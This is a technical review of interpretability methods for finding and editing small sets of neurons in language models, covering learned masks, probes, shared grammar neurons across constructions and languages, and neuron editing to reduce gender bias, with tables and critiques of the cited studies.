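$$\bar{h}_i = (1 - m_i)\,f_i(\bar{g}_i) + m_i\,h'_i$$

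Here $h'_i$ is the component's value on the edited text, and $f_i(\bar{g}_i)$ is what it computes from its current input, which already reflects any changes in earlier layers. The goal is to find the set of at most $S$ components with the largest joint effect. For gender bias, the measure is again a ratio of probabilities. This ratio can grow without limit and make the gradients unstable, so Yan and colleagues optimise a transformed version. They adjust the penalty during training and stop when the mask reaches the desired size.

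In GPT-2 medium on Winogender, a dataset of sentences about occupations and pronouns, their method ran 1.76 times as fast as top-k selection and 229 times as fast as greedy selection. Its sets had a larger effect than the top-k sets and nearly as large an effect as the greedy ones. This is good evidence that interactions matter for gender bias and that a mask can take account of them. However, the speed comparison is with a ranking that intervenes on every component. Ranking by gradients takes only a few passes per prompt and can also find small sets. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used gradients to find about 100 MLP neurons that are enough to control a model's subject-verb agreement.

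A mask can also select what to keep instead of what to change. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest part of GPT-2 small that still gives the right answer when everything else takes its values from an edited prompt. One of their tasks uses prompts such as "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't", where the model should prefer "he". They trained gates for whole blocks, attention heads and single neurons at the same time, and turning off a block also turns off all its neurons.

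For the pronoun task, the mask turned off 75% of the MLP blocks and 91.1% of the neurons in the MLPs' first layer, and the remaining network still chose the right pronoun 98.4% of the time. That leaves about 3,300 of 36,864 neurons, compared with about five in the LSTM. The counts differ because the networks are different, and because a few neurons can flip a preference, whereas keeping the behaviour requires every part that contributes to it. The remaining network reproduced GPT-2's probabilities less closely than one found by removing connections between heads and blocks.

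*WASD* (2026) applies the same idea to a single prompt. The method searches for a few neurons that, when held at their current values, keep the output the same in at least a chosen share of edited versions of the prompt.

### Masks over weights

*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) puts the same kind of gates on a model's weights, the fixed numbers that connect its neurons. A gate at 0 removes its weights for every text, whereas an intervention on a neuron changes a value in one run. The masked matrices in BERT have about 42 million weights, but by default the method uses one gate for all of a neuron's weights in a matrix, which reduces the number of gates to 55,296.

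The purpose is different too. Cao and colleagues train the mask together with a new classifier, and ask whether some part of BERT can label words by part of speech, analyse sentence structure or recognise names. Like a probe, this tests whether BERT contains the information, not whether BERT uses it. They therefore compared the mask with an ordinary MLP probe, on trained BERT and on a copy with random weights everywhere except in the embeddings. The figures are scores out of 100:

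| Task | Trained, mask | Trained, probe | Random, mask | Random, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 90.3 | 87.5 | 86.5 |
| Sentence structure | 86.9 | 76.7 | 54.3 | 54.1 |
| Names | 87.9 | 84.8 | 68.1 | 69.4 |

The mask did better than the probe on trained BERT and about as well as the probe on the random copy. But its scores on the random copy were high, partly because the embeddings still identify each word, which is often enough to tell its part of speech. The mask and classifier can also construct a solution that the model never learned. The mask still reached 71.5 on parts of speech when the embeddings were random as well.

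Haider and colleagues replace neurons' values with values from an edited prompt, rather than with zero or their mean. They reason that a large network can contain a part that performs a task by chance, and that training a mask may find that part instead of the mechanism the model normally uses. Values from an edited prompt make the chance part harder to find, because they push the model towards the wrong answer.

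### Selecting neurons with a probe

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, train a linear classifier to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the neurons' values. They then rank the neurons by the size of their weights in the classifier. The training loss has two penalties on the weights $w$:

$$L(w) = -\sum_i \log P_w(l_i \mid x_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_j |w_j| + \lambda_2 \sum_j w_j^2$$

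The $\lambda_1$ penalty pushes small weights to zero, and by itself it may keep only one of several similar neurons. The $\lambda_2$ penalty spreads weight across similar neurons, so groups of them can rank highly together.

In an LSTM translation model, the classifier identified English parts of speech with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 91.6% from giving each word its most common label. Accuracy fell to 69.8% when all but the top 10% of neurons were set to zero, and to 15.8% when only the bottom 10% were kept. But when Dalvi and colleagues trained a new classifier on each group, accuracy was 89.1% for the top group and 80.6% for the bottom. The information is therefore spread widely across neurons, and the weights of one classifier show which neurons that classifier relies on.

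Individual weights don't show how much a set of neurons reveals as a whole. One could select neurons greedily by the accuracy of a probe, but this means training a new probe for every candidate set, or about 37,000 probes to choose 50 of BERT's 768 neurons. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, avoid this with a probe that they train only once. For each value $v$ of a property, such as singular or plural, they fit a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_v$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_v$ to all the neurons together. To get the probe for a set $S$, one deletes the entries for all other neurons:

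$$p(v \mid h_S) \propto p(v)\; \mathcal{N}\big(h_S;\ \mu_{v,S},\ \Sigma_{v,S}\big)$$

Each step then adds the neuron that most improves the probe's predictions on separate data. The covariances account for overlap, so an exact copy of a chosen neuron adds nothing.

Across 36 languages, about 35 of the 768 neurons in multilingual BERT's last layer captured most of the information the probe could find about a grammatical property. In English, two neurons largely separated past from present tense. The probe assumes that neurons follow a Gaussian distribution, but many don't, and adding them can make its estimates worse. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) drops this assumption and trains one probe whose parameters work for every subset of neurons.

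### Does the model use the neurons that a probe selects?

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) compared three ways to rank neurons: Dalvi's classifier weights, the greedy Gaussian probe, and a simpler method that uses no probe. The simpler method averages each neuron's value over two groups of words, such as singular and plural, and ranks neurons by the difference between the averages. They tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer in multilingual BERT.

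Studies had usually judged a ranking by the accuracy of the probe that produced it. To separate the effect of the ranking from that of the probe, Antverg and Belinkov gave each of two probes the other's ranking, as well as random and reversed ones. In about half of the combinations, one probe with a random or reversed ranking did better than the other probe with its own ranking. High accuracy can therefore come from the probe instead of the neurons. The Gaussian probe in particular tended to memorise each word's label.

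They then changed the top-ranked neurons and let BERT predict the word from the altered values. They counted a success only if the intended property changed and the word otherwise stayed the same, for example if "makes" became "made" rather than "prepared". Setting neurons to zero had almost no effect. In layer 2, they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons without changing BERT's predictions, and when errors appeared, BERT mostly predicted common words or punctuation.

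Moving the neurons towards their average value for the other label worked much better. In layer 12, each ranking reached the following success rates before adding more neurons stopped helping, with the number of neurons in brackets:

| Property | Classifier weights | Gaussian probe | Difference in averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
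| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The Gaussian ranking was the best for probing with small sets but the worst here. The simple ranking mostly did best here, although it was usually behind in probing. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the neurons that best encode a property partly overlap with those the model uses.

The experiment favours the simple ranking, though. It moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its two averages. The simple ranking selects the neurons where this difference is largest, so it makes the largest total change for a given number of neurons. Some of its advantage may come from the size of that change. A fairer test would make the total change equal for all three rankings. The finding that accurate probing doesn't guarantee a strong effect on the output still holds.

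### Neurons that several models share

One can also select neurons without specifying a property. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, assumed that separately trained models develop similar neurons for whatever matters most. They trained 18 LSTM models, three for each of five target languages and three that simply copied English. One of their scores for a neuron is its strongest correlation $\rho$ with any neuron $j$ in any other model $m'$:

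$$\text{score}(x_i^m) = \max_{j,\ m' \neq m} \big|\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})\big|$$

To test this ranking, they set neurons to zero and measured translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for similarity to human translations. Zeroing the top 50 of the 500 neurons in an English–Spanish model lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, compared with 2 to 3 for the bottom 50. The shared neurons matter for translation, but many of them track a word's position in the sentence or respond to particular words, so a high rank doesn't show that a neuron is tied to any one grammatical behaviour.

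To control a specific property, Bau and colleagues chose neurons by how well each one predicted the property in the translation. They changed these neurons' values at the relevant words. Changing a single neuron turned past tense into present in 67% of cases and present into past in 49%. For number and grammatical gender, the best results were 37% and 21%, each with five neurons, and changing more didn't help. They suggest that number and gender are spread over more neurons than tense. But they chose the neurons individually, so a set chosen for its joint effect might have done better.

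*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes another way to choose a set. The method takes the neurons with the highest gradient scores on each prompt, groups those that often appear together, and tests each group by intervening on new prompts. It can find neurons that matter only for some prompts, which averaging scores across prompts would hide. But like top-k selection, it starts from individual neurons' scores, so it can miss neurons that matter only in combination.

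### What each method optimises, and how it can fail

| Method | A set scores well if |
|---|---|
| Mask with learned values (De Cao) | some fixed values for a few neurons flip the model's choice |
| Mask with counterfactual values (Yan) | its joint effect is large |
| Mask for what to keep (Haider) | the behaviour survives when all other parts take values from an edited prompt |
| Mask over weights (Cao) | the remaining network can do the task with a new classifier |
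| Probe (Dalvi, Torroba Hennigen) | its activations predict the property |
| Agreement between models (Bau) | each neuron closely matches one in another model |

Training a mask can end in a local optimum, where no small change improves the solution even though a better one exists. Neurons A and B from the earlier example have an effect of 10 together and none alone. Suppose that with partly open gates their effect is $10\,z_A z_B$. If both gates start at 0.5, opening either one further increases the effect at a rate of 5. With a penalty of 2 per gate, both open fully, so training selects the pair that top-k and greedy selection miss. But if both start at 0.1, the rate is 1, which is less than the penalty, so they close and stay closed. Cao and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the penalty at zero for the first quarter of training and then raising it gradually.

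Which neurons a learned mask selects can also depend on chance. If two neurons carry the same information, the mask needs to include only one, and which one it includes can vary randomly between runs. In the subject-only experiment on gender bias, De Cao and colleagues found three units in all ten runs and seven others in only 10% to 60% of runs. The masks for agreement were nearly always about the same size across five LSTMs trained from different starting points, with 4.7 units on average, but a stable size doesn't mean that repeated runs select the same units.

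Learned values may also be ones the neurons never take. An LSTM unit's output is always strictly between −1 and 1, yet many of the values De Cao and colleagues learned round to −1.00 or 1.00. Setting a unit to such an extreme could change the verb's number even if the unit's normal variation hardly affects agreement. Antverg and Belinkov moved their top-ranked neuron by eight times the difference between the two averages. Counterfactual activations avoid such extremes for single neurons, but a set of neurons can still have a combination of values that no text produces.

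Mueller and colleagues warn that learned masks can overfit with too little data. In the LSTM experiment on gender bias, the 200 test sentences came from the same templates and professions as the training sentences, so we can't tell from the 100% success rate whether the same units would work in other kinds of sentences.

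## Do different grammatical rules use the same neurons in recent models?

In recent models, different kinds of agreement share some of their neurons, while most other grammatical rules share few. In the seven models that Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested, a subject–verb construction shared on average 23% of its most responsive neurons with other kinds of agreement, such as "these books", and 7% with constructions that don't involve agreement. Earlier studies of overlap by Finlayson and colleagues and Mueller and colleagues compared only sentence structures within subject–verb agreement. Whether the shared neurons apply a common rule is less clear, because Kryvosheieva and colleagues chose them by their response to correct and incorrect sentences, not by their effect on the output.

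### A method from brain imaging

Neuroscientists locate the brain's language areas by finding the places that respond more when a person reads sentences than when the same person reads strings of invented words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to language models in *The LLM Language Network*. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 invented words, and ranked the coordinates of the layer outputs by how much more active they were on the sentences.

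Setting the top 1% of neurons to zero left the models unable to write coherently. Given "The quick brown fox", Gemma-2B continued with "liquido sota(.)uggoon3", but when the same number of random neurons were removed instead, it wrote "jumped over the lazy lamb". Across ten models, removing even the top 0.125% (about 164 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B) had a large effect on three language benchmarks, of 0.8 standard deviations compared with 0.1 for random neurons.

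Sentences differ from non-words in vocabulary, meaning and grammar, so comparing the two can't isolate any one of these. The method was also less reliable for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared hard and easy arithmetic to look for reasoning neurons, and found the expected pattern of damage in only three of ten models. To look for neurons that track what people think, they compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs, and found the expected pattern in only four of the ten.

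### Contrasting correct and incorrect sentences

Kryvosheieva and colleagues narrowed the contrast to grammar. They used BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 pairs of sentences for each of 67 English constructions. The two sentences in a pair are nearly identical, but only one is grammatical, as in "She reads these books" and "She reads these book". The models were GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2-3B, Falcon3-3B, Phi-4-mini, Gemma-3-4B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and Mistral-7B, with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each model and construction, the selection has three steps:

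1. Run the model on every sentence and record the absolute value of each neuron $h$ at the last token.
2. Compare the averages for the grammatical sentences ($g$) and the ungrammatical ones ($u$) with Welch's t-test, where $s^2$ is the variance within a group and $n$ the number of sentences in it:

$$t = \frac{\text{mean}_g\,|h| - \text{mean}_u\,|h|}{\sqrt{s_g^2/n + s_u^2/n}}$$

3. Keep the 1% of neurons with the highest $t$, which is 768 neurons in GPT-2 XL and 1,310 in Mistral.

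This is top-k selection with a score that needs only one run per sentence and no interventions. However, the method never selects a neuron that is more active on ungrammatical sentences, because its $t$ is negative. A neuron whose activation changes from −2 to 2 scores zero because its absolute value stays the same. The method could therefore miss Gemma 2B's agreement neuron, which is positive for plural and negative for singular.

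The choice of the last token matters more. A left-to-right model has already assigned a probability to every word by the time it reads the last one, so activations at that point can't affect the probability of the sentence. In "She reads these book", the choice between "book" and "books" depends on activations at "these" and earlier, which are the same whichever word follows. Contrasting the two sentences at the last token therefore favours neurons that respond to a mistake after it has happened. A neuron like unit 776 in the LSTM, which stores the subject's number until the verb, would have the same value in "the boys greet" and "the boys greets" when the model predicts the verb.

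### Stable sets with very different effects

To check whether the method finds the same neurons on new sentences, the researchers split each construction's pairs into two halves and selected neurons using each half. The two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their neurons, depending on the construction. Two random sets would share 1%. When the researchers took only grammatical sentences and labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random, the overlap was 1.03%, so the higher overlap doesn't come from a few neurons with extreme values.

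Although Kryvosheieva and colleagues argue otherwise, this control can't fully rule out effects of BLiMP's sentence templates, because random labels remove every consistent difference between the two groups, including irrelevant ones such as word order. Other test sets, some with natural sentences, provide better evidence. The neurons found with these sets for subject–verb agreement and for questions overlapped with those from BLiMP significantly more than expected by chance (p = 0.03).

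Setting the stable sets to zero reduced accuracy on the other half of the sentences by very different amounts across the seven models. Accuracy fell by 20.91 percentage points in Gemma, 12.72 in Mistral and only 0.76 in DeepSeek. The other four models lost between 3.9 and 5.5 points. Gemma and Mistral account for 63% of the total loss, and without them the average loss would be 3.9 points instead of 7.61. DeepSeek lost less than the 1.68 points that the models lost on average when random sets were set to zero, so there is little sign that its selected neurons matter.

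The size of the set also changes the comparison:

| Neurons set to zero | Loss, selected (points) | Loss, random (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 |

Increasing the set size from 1% to 5% doubles the damage from selected neurons but multiplies the damage from random ones by more than seven. The smaller sets therefore give clearer evidence that the selected neurons are relevant to grammar.

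Ablating the most stable sets did not do the most damage. Across the 67 constructions, the correlation between a set's stability and the change in accuracy was 0.164 (p = 0.18). The change in accuracy is negative when ablation does harm, so a positive correlation means that ablating more stable sets did, if anything, slightly less harm. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.39, so the data are consistent with at most a very weak relationship in the direction one might expect, where ablating more stable sets does more harm.

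The data may hide some of the relationship between stability and damage, because all the sets were fairly stable and two models dominate the average damage. But there is also no strong reason to expect the two measures to agree. Stability shows that the t-test selects similar neurons each time, but as with probes, the model may not use what the test finds. Even when the model does use a set, other neurons may make up for its loss. A high overlap between halves therefore can't replace an intervention, and the average damage across all constructions doesn't show that the model uses the set for any particular one.

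### Which constructions share neurons?

The researchers then compared all 2,211 pairs of constructions. BLiMP groups the constructions into 12 categories taken from linguistic theory. The figures are percentage overlaps averaged across the seven models, and chance is 1%.

| Category | Within the category | With other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement ("these books") | 68.9 | 10.1 |
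| Subject–verb agreement ("the boys greet") | 40.3 | 9.5 |
| Anaphor agreement ("she … herself") | 23.1 | 7.8 |
| Ellipsis (leaving out repeated words) | 13.6 | 4.5 |
| Filler–gap ("what did she read") | 13.2 | 5.2 |
| Control and raising ("she seems to sleep") | 13.1 | 6.8 |
| Argument structure (which objects a verb takes) | 12.6 | 7.3 |
| Negative polarity ("nobody ever") | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Islands (phrases that questions can't reach into) | 4.9 | 2.3 |
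| Binding (what "himself" can refer to) | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| Quantifiers ("at least", "every") | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Irregular forms ("broke", "broken") | 4.3 | 5.7 |

No neuron in any model was in the sets for all 67 constructions. The most widely shared one, in Gemma, was in 52. The models therefore don't seem to have a general group of grammar neurons, and several of the linguists' categories barely match the way constructions share neurons. In the last two rows, constructions shared slightly more neurons with other categories than with their own.

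The three kinds of agreement share more neurons with one another than with constructions that don't involve agreement. Determiner–noun constructions shared 22.1% of their neurons with the other two kinds, subject–verb constructions shared 23.2%, and anaphor constructions shared 15.3%. Their overlap with constructions that don't involve agreement was between 5.7% and 8.2%. By these figures, more than three quarters of the neurons differ between types of agreement, although the paper's title says that different types recruit "the same units".

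The overlaps within categories partly reflect how similar the test sentences are. BLiMP's eight determiner–noun constructions differ only in whether there is an adjective, whether the noun is regular or irregular, and whether the error is in the noun or the determiner. The figure for anaphor agreement comes from a single pair of constructions, one about number and one about gender.

Location can also account for some of the overlap. In a separate search of the attention and MLP outputs, the neurons for determiner–noun and subject–verb agreement were mostly in the final layers, while those for negative polarity and questions were mostly in the first layers. If two random sets, each with 1% of a model's neurons, fall within the same tenth of the model, they share 10% of their neurons by chance, so location alone can't explain overlaps of 40% or 69%.

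The scoring method can also raise or lower the measured overlap. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe another measure, the syntactic selectivity index, which scores how much more strongly a neuron distinguishes correct from incorrect sentences in one construction than in others. Researchers have used it to follow specialised neurons through training, and found that removing them makes models worse at predicting grammatical sentences. Because the index is relative, it will rank a neuron like the one shared by 52 constructions low. Selecting neurons this way would probably show less overlap in the same model.

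### A shared rule or shared word endings?

Agreement errors in English often involve the ending "-s", as in "these book" and "the boys greets". Neurons that respond to plural endings could produce an overlap even if the model handles the two kinds of agreement separately. Several tests of this possibility in the data give conflicting results.

The irregular nouns suggest that spelling is not the main cause of the overlap. Half of the eight determiner–noun constructions use nouns such as "man" and "men", so 16 of the 28 possible pairs match a regular construction with an irregular one. No pair in the study shared more than 86.05% of its neurons. Even if the other 12 pairs reached that maximum, the 16 mixed pairs would have to average at least 56% to produce the overall average of 68.9%. Most of the shared neurons therefore respond whether or not the noun takes "-s". They could still be responding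 to "this" and "these", which occur with both kinds of noun.

The lexical control gives less support to the idea that these neurons are specific to grammar. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but broke no grammatical rule. They then selected the neurons that distinguished the original sentences from the altered ones. These included 13.3% of the neurons in the agreement sets. Because this is below the 15–23% shared between kinds of agreement, they conclude that the agreement neurons mainly capture grammar. But it is well above the 6–8% that agreement shares with other grammatical rules, so some of the shared neurons may respond to unexpected words.

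The Russian results, which come only from Gemma, give some support to the word-ending explanation. Russian agreement categories shared 22–26% of their neurons with one another and 16–19% with other constructions, a much smaller gap than in English. Two of the four categories most clearly separated from the rest, word inflection and word formation, concern the form of individual words. Their within-category overlaps were 43.8% and 33.5%. Agreement between subject and predicate, the closest match to the English subject–verb category, overlapped by only 21.4% within the category, slightly less than its overlap with other kinds of agreement.

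In Chinese, different kinds of agreement share few neurons. Constructions about pronoun number shared 31.8% of their neurons with each other but 2.1% with other kinds of agreement. The figures were 10.9% and 0.5% for classifiers, the words that Chinese places between a numeral and a noun, and 8.6% and 2.5% for pronoun gender. Overlap between categories is close to the 1% expected by chance, so the paper's claim that its English pattern holds in Chinese is true only of overlap within categories. These rules may have less in common in Chinese because the choice of classifier depends on meaning, such as the shape of an object, and verbs don't change with their subject.

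### Overlap between languages

Gemma's agreement neurons for Russian and English overlapped by 10.0% on average, about twice the overlap between Russian agreement and other kinds of English constructions. For Chinese and English, the overlap was 2.2%. Most of this overlap came from classifiers, while the two pronoun categories overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

The researchers selected neurons for subject–verb agreement in 90 languages to test whether similar languages share more of them. The overlap between two languages ranged from zero for Tamil and Breton to 71.8% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech. For the 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions, they compared each pair's overlap with the similarity of the two grammars. The rank correlation was 0.46 across 1,586 pairs, so languages with similar grammar tend to share more agreement neurons.

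The reported p-value, about $10^{-83}$, overstates the certainty because each language appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations. Languages with similar grammar also tend to have related vocabulary, and often the same alphabet and similar endings. Serbo-Croatian and Czech share all three. The correlation is consistent with a shared rule, but it would also appear if neurons responded to pieces of words that related languages share.

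### Does a set chosen for one rule affect another?

If two rules depend on the same neurons, disabling the neurons chosen for one should also harm the other. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested each set only on the construction it was chosen for, and they describe their analyses as mainly correlational. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), a later study with two of the same researchers, tested whether disabling the neurons for one rule harms others, using six larger models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

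The researchers used 46 tasks: eight on language, 20 on formal reasoning such as arithmetic and code, nine on physical reasoning and nine on social reasoning. For each task, they used attribution patching to estimate every MLP neuron's effect on the answer, and kept the top 0.1%. They then ran the model on a different task and replaced these neurons' activations with those from that task's counterfactual input. For example, neurons chosen using "these men" and "this man" might take their values from "the key" while the model reads "the keys". This measures the neurons' joint effect on a task that wasn't used to select them.

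Changing the neurons chosen for one language task lowered accuracy on the other language tasks by 20.4% on average, and on reasoning tasks by less than 0.5%. Han and colleagues got similar results when they instead set the neurons to zero or to their average value. So at least some of the shared neurons affect more than one rule.

This is stronger evidence than overlap alone, but five of the eight language tasks test agreement, where the rules already looked most alike. Three of those five are variants of determiner–noun agreement. The other three tasks test negative polarity, the inflection of invented words, and categories such as "a dog is an animal". There are 56 ways to choose neurons on one language task and test them on another, and in 20 of them both tasks test agreement. A high average could therefore reflect strong transfer between kinds of agreement and much weaker transfer elsewhere.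 It also doesn't show what the shared neurons do, since a neuron that only detects plurals would affect every rule about number.

These neurons are more selective than the ones found earlier using non-words. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that a model without its language neurons could no longer understand its input, so it failed at every task presented in words. In the later study, the models kept most of their reasoning ability but made grammatical mistakes. Both studies call their sets language neurons, but AlKhamissi and colleagues selected neurons that distinguish text from non-words, while the later study selected neurons for particular choices between words.

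Two other recent studies used different methods to find components involved in grammar. Kong et al., in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, started with a small group of neurons whose values have an unusual statistical distribution, and removed their output only when the input to the activation function was negative. This harmed grammar much more than a control ablation that made the model equally bad at predicting text overall. The control did more harm on tests unrelated to grammar, so the difference can't come from one intervention being stronger. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, looked for mechanisms shared by several constructions. Manipulating the components they found improved the models' judgements of which sentences are acceptable, and general damage is a less plausible explanation for an improvement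 than for a loss of accuracy.

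## Can changing gender neurons reduce bias in recent models?

Careful changes to gender neurons have modestly reduced measured bias in recent models, but careless changes have damaged other abilities. In *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, Yu and Ananiadou (2025) edited 50 neurons in Llama 3 8B, which lowered one measure of gender bias by 19% and scores on general ability tests by up to 2.5 points. When they switched off only two neurons in an older Llama model, its arithmetic accuracy dropped from 51.9% to 7.5%.

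In the GPT-2 experiments, researchers located bias by copying neuron values from a prompt about a man into a prompt about a nurse. A model in everyday use has no second prompt to copy from, so an edit to reduce bias usually switches the neurons off or rescales them on every text, including texts unrelated to gender. None of the studies below edited a model with more than 8 billion parameters.

### Feminine, masculine and neutral neurons

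You and colleagues looked for three sets of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, one each for feminine, masculine and gender-neutral language. They used two collections of sentences. GCGender has 4,176 sentences that describe people with stereotyped adjectives, together with neutral rewrites. InclusiveGender has 25,800 sentences written by GPT-4o, each with one gendered or neutral noun and at least one matching pronoun, such as "policewoman" and "she".

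For each neuron, the researchers compare its activation on all the tokens of one category $g$ with its activation on the tokens of the other two, $\neg g$. Let $\mu$ be the mean activation, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $p$ the share of tokens on which the activation is positive. The score has three parts:

$$d_g = \frac{\mu_g - \mu_{\neg g}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_{\neg g}^2)/2}}$$

$$\Delta_g = \ln\frac{p_g}{1-p_g} - \ln\frac{p_{\neg g}}{1-p_{\neg g}}$$

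$$r_g = \frac{\mu_g - \mu_{\neg g}}{|\mu_{\neg g}| + \epsilon}$$

The first part, $d$, is the difference in means relative to the spread. The second, $\Delta$, compares how often the neuron is active, and the third, $r$, is the proportional difference in means. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose a neuron has a mean of 0.6 on feminine sentences and 0.2 on the others, with a variance of 0.16 in both groups, and is positive on 30% of the tokens in the feminine sentences and 10% in the others. Then $d$ is 1.0, $\Delta$ is 1.35 and $r$ is about 2.

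The researchers normalise the three parts and combine them into an "exclusivity score". A neuron joins the set for the category where this score is highest if it also passes several thresholds. By default, $d$ must reach 0.5, $\Delta$ must reach 0.7, and the neuron must be positive on at least 8% of the category's tokens. Like the t-test for grammar neurons, this selection method uses only the neurons' responses to text, without any intervention.

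### Keeping one set and switching off the others

To test the sets, You and colleagues asked the models to rewrite sentences in a feminine, masculine or neutral form. When the target was feminine, they switched off the masculine and neutral neurons. They then counted words from lists of 139 masculine, 127 feminine and 112 neutral terms, and divided each count by the total number of words. They call the result a success if the share of target words stays the same or rises while the other two shares fall.

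The table gives the reported change in the share of target words, in percentage points, compared with the same model without masking.

| Model and sentences | Feminine | Masculine | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, InclusiveGender | +0.17 | +0.02 | +0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5, GCGender | +0.07 | +0.06 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1, InclusiveGender | +0.89 | +0.33 | −0.31 |
| Llama 3.1, GCGender | +0.10 | +0.76 | 0.00 |

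Even the largest change only raised the share of feminine words in Llama's answers from 7.55% to 8.44%, or about one more feminine word in every eight answers. The share of neutral words rose in only one of the four tests with a neutral target. The researchers acknowledge that their neutral set may include neurons that aren't specific to gender. Their list of neutral words has a similar problem, since it includes "manager" and "students", which can appear in a sentence about a woman as easily as in a neutral one.

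Some of the reported changes also conflict with the detailed results in the appendix. When Llama wrote masculine versions of InclusiveGender sentences, the share of feminine words rose from 0.89% to 1.54%, but the change is reported as −0.65. For Qwen's masculine versions of GCGender sentences, the reported changes show both non-target shares falling, but the appendix shows both rising. According to the appendix results, the method meets its own criterion in seven of the twelve tests instead of nine.

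The results also depend on the thresholds. You and colleagues tried 13 alternatives to the default setting for Qwen's feminine versions of GCGender sentences. The change in the share of feminine words ranged from −0.22 to +0.08 and was positive in only four of them. Only the default met the criterion. Its figures match the main result exactly, so the researchers seem to have compared the settings on the test sentences. The small success may therefore come partly from picking the best of 14 settings.

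For comparison, the researchers tested two existing methods. LAPE selects neurons that are active mainly for one category, and sNeuron-TST takes the most active neurons for each category and drops those that categories share. Both changed the output much more and usually reduced the share of target words. The share fell partly because the answers got longer. With sNeuron-TST, the share of feminine words in Qwen's answers fell from 7.98% to 4.18%, although the number per answer rose from 2.10 to 2.27, as the answers grew from about 26 words to 54. The comparison shows that these methods disrupted the model more, but it doesn't show that their neurons have less to do with gender.

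The study has no control with random sets of neurons, in the main text or the appendices. This matters because the criterion favours interventions that do very little. Switching off neurons unrelated to gender would leave all three shares almost unchanged, as in many of the reported results. The test also never changes the neurons for the target gender. A more direct test would switch off the feminine set while asking for a feminine sentence.

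### What human raters noticed

The human ratings were more favourable. Two people rated 200 outputs without knowing which came from the masked models. One found that masking raised the proportion expressing only the target gender from 85.4% to 99.0%, and the other found a rise from 86.9% to 94.4%. They disagreed about whether masking helped outputs keep the original idea, with one finding a rise from 98.0% to 100% and the other a drop from 93.4% to 85.9%.

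The examples show both the improvement and the loss of meaning. Asked for a feminine version of a sentence about a police officer, the unmasked model wrote "The police said she would take care of her duties". The masked model used "policewoman", so the noun matched the pronoun. But in another example, a chairwoman announcing her decision became "The man communicated his decision to the board", which leaves out that the person chairs the board.

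With masking, the raters judged about 8 to 14 more sentences in every 100 to be correct, a larger gain than the word counts showed. Averaged over the twelve tests, masking added about three target words per 100 answers and removed about two words from the other categories. The word lists can miss differences that a reader would notice, but 200 outputs are also a small sample. Without a control that masks random sets of neurons, we can't tell how much of the gain depends on the selected neurons.

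### Gendered wording and stereotypes

This experiment measures how well a model follows an instruction about gender. Stereotyping concerns which gender the model defaults to when the prompt doesn't specify one, as in "The nurse said that". A model could become better at writing "policewoman" on request and still refer to every nurse as "she". The experiment didn't test these defaults, so its results aren't evidence about whether stereotyping decreased.

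Conversely, an edit that targets stereotypes can also weaken factual links, such as the one between "sister" and "she", as Veloso and Schütze found in Llama 3.1 8B.

How one measures bias also affects whether an edit appears to work. Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, trained GPT-2 small further on text with the gendered words swapped. On CrowS-Pairs, a collection of paired sentences, the model then scored the stereotyped sentence higher in 55.0% of pairs, down from 56.9%, where 50% is neutral. But on one of six tests of association with gender, the score rose from −0.02 to 0.86, where zero means no association.

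### Selecting neurons by their effect on a stereotype

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil is in the Neurons*, selected neurons by their estimated influence on the output. They gave BERT prompts such as "The Gender of this lonely person is", followed by a gap, and compared the probabilities of "female" and "male". Their score applies integrated gradients to the gap between the two probabilities. If $\bar{n}$ is the neuron's normal value and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two words, then

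$$\text{IG}^2(n) = \bar{n} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial\, \big|P(d_1 \mid \alpha \bar{n}) - P(d_2 \mid \alpha \bar{n})\big|}{\partial n}\, d\alpha$$

Liu and colleagues approximate the integral in 20 steps, raising the neuron's value from zero to its normal level. They then switch off every neuron that scores at least 20% of the maximum score. For gender, they switched off about one neuron per type of prompt in BERT.

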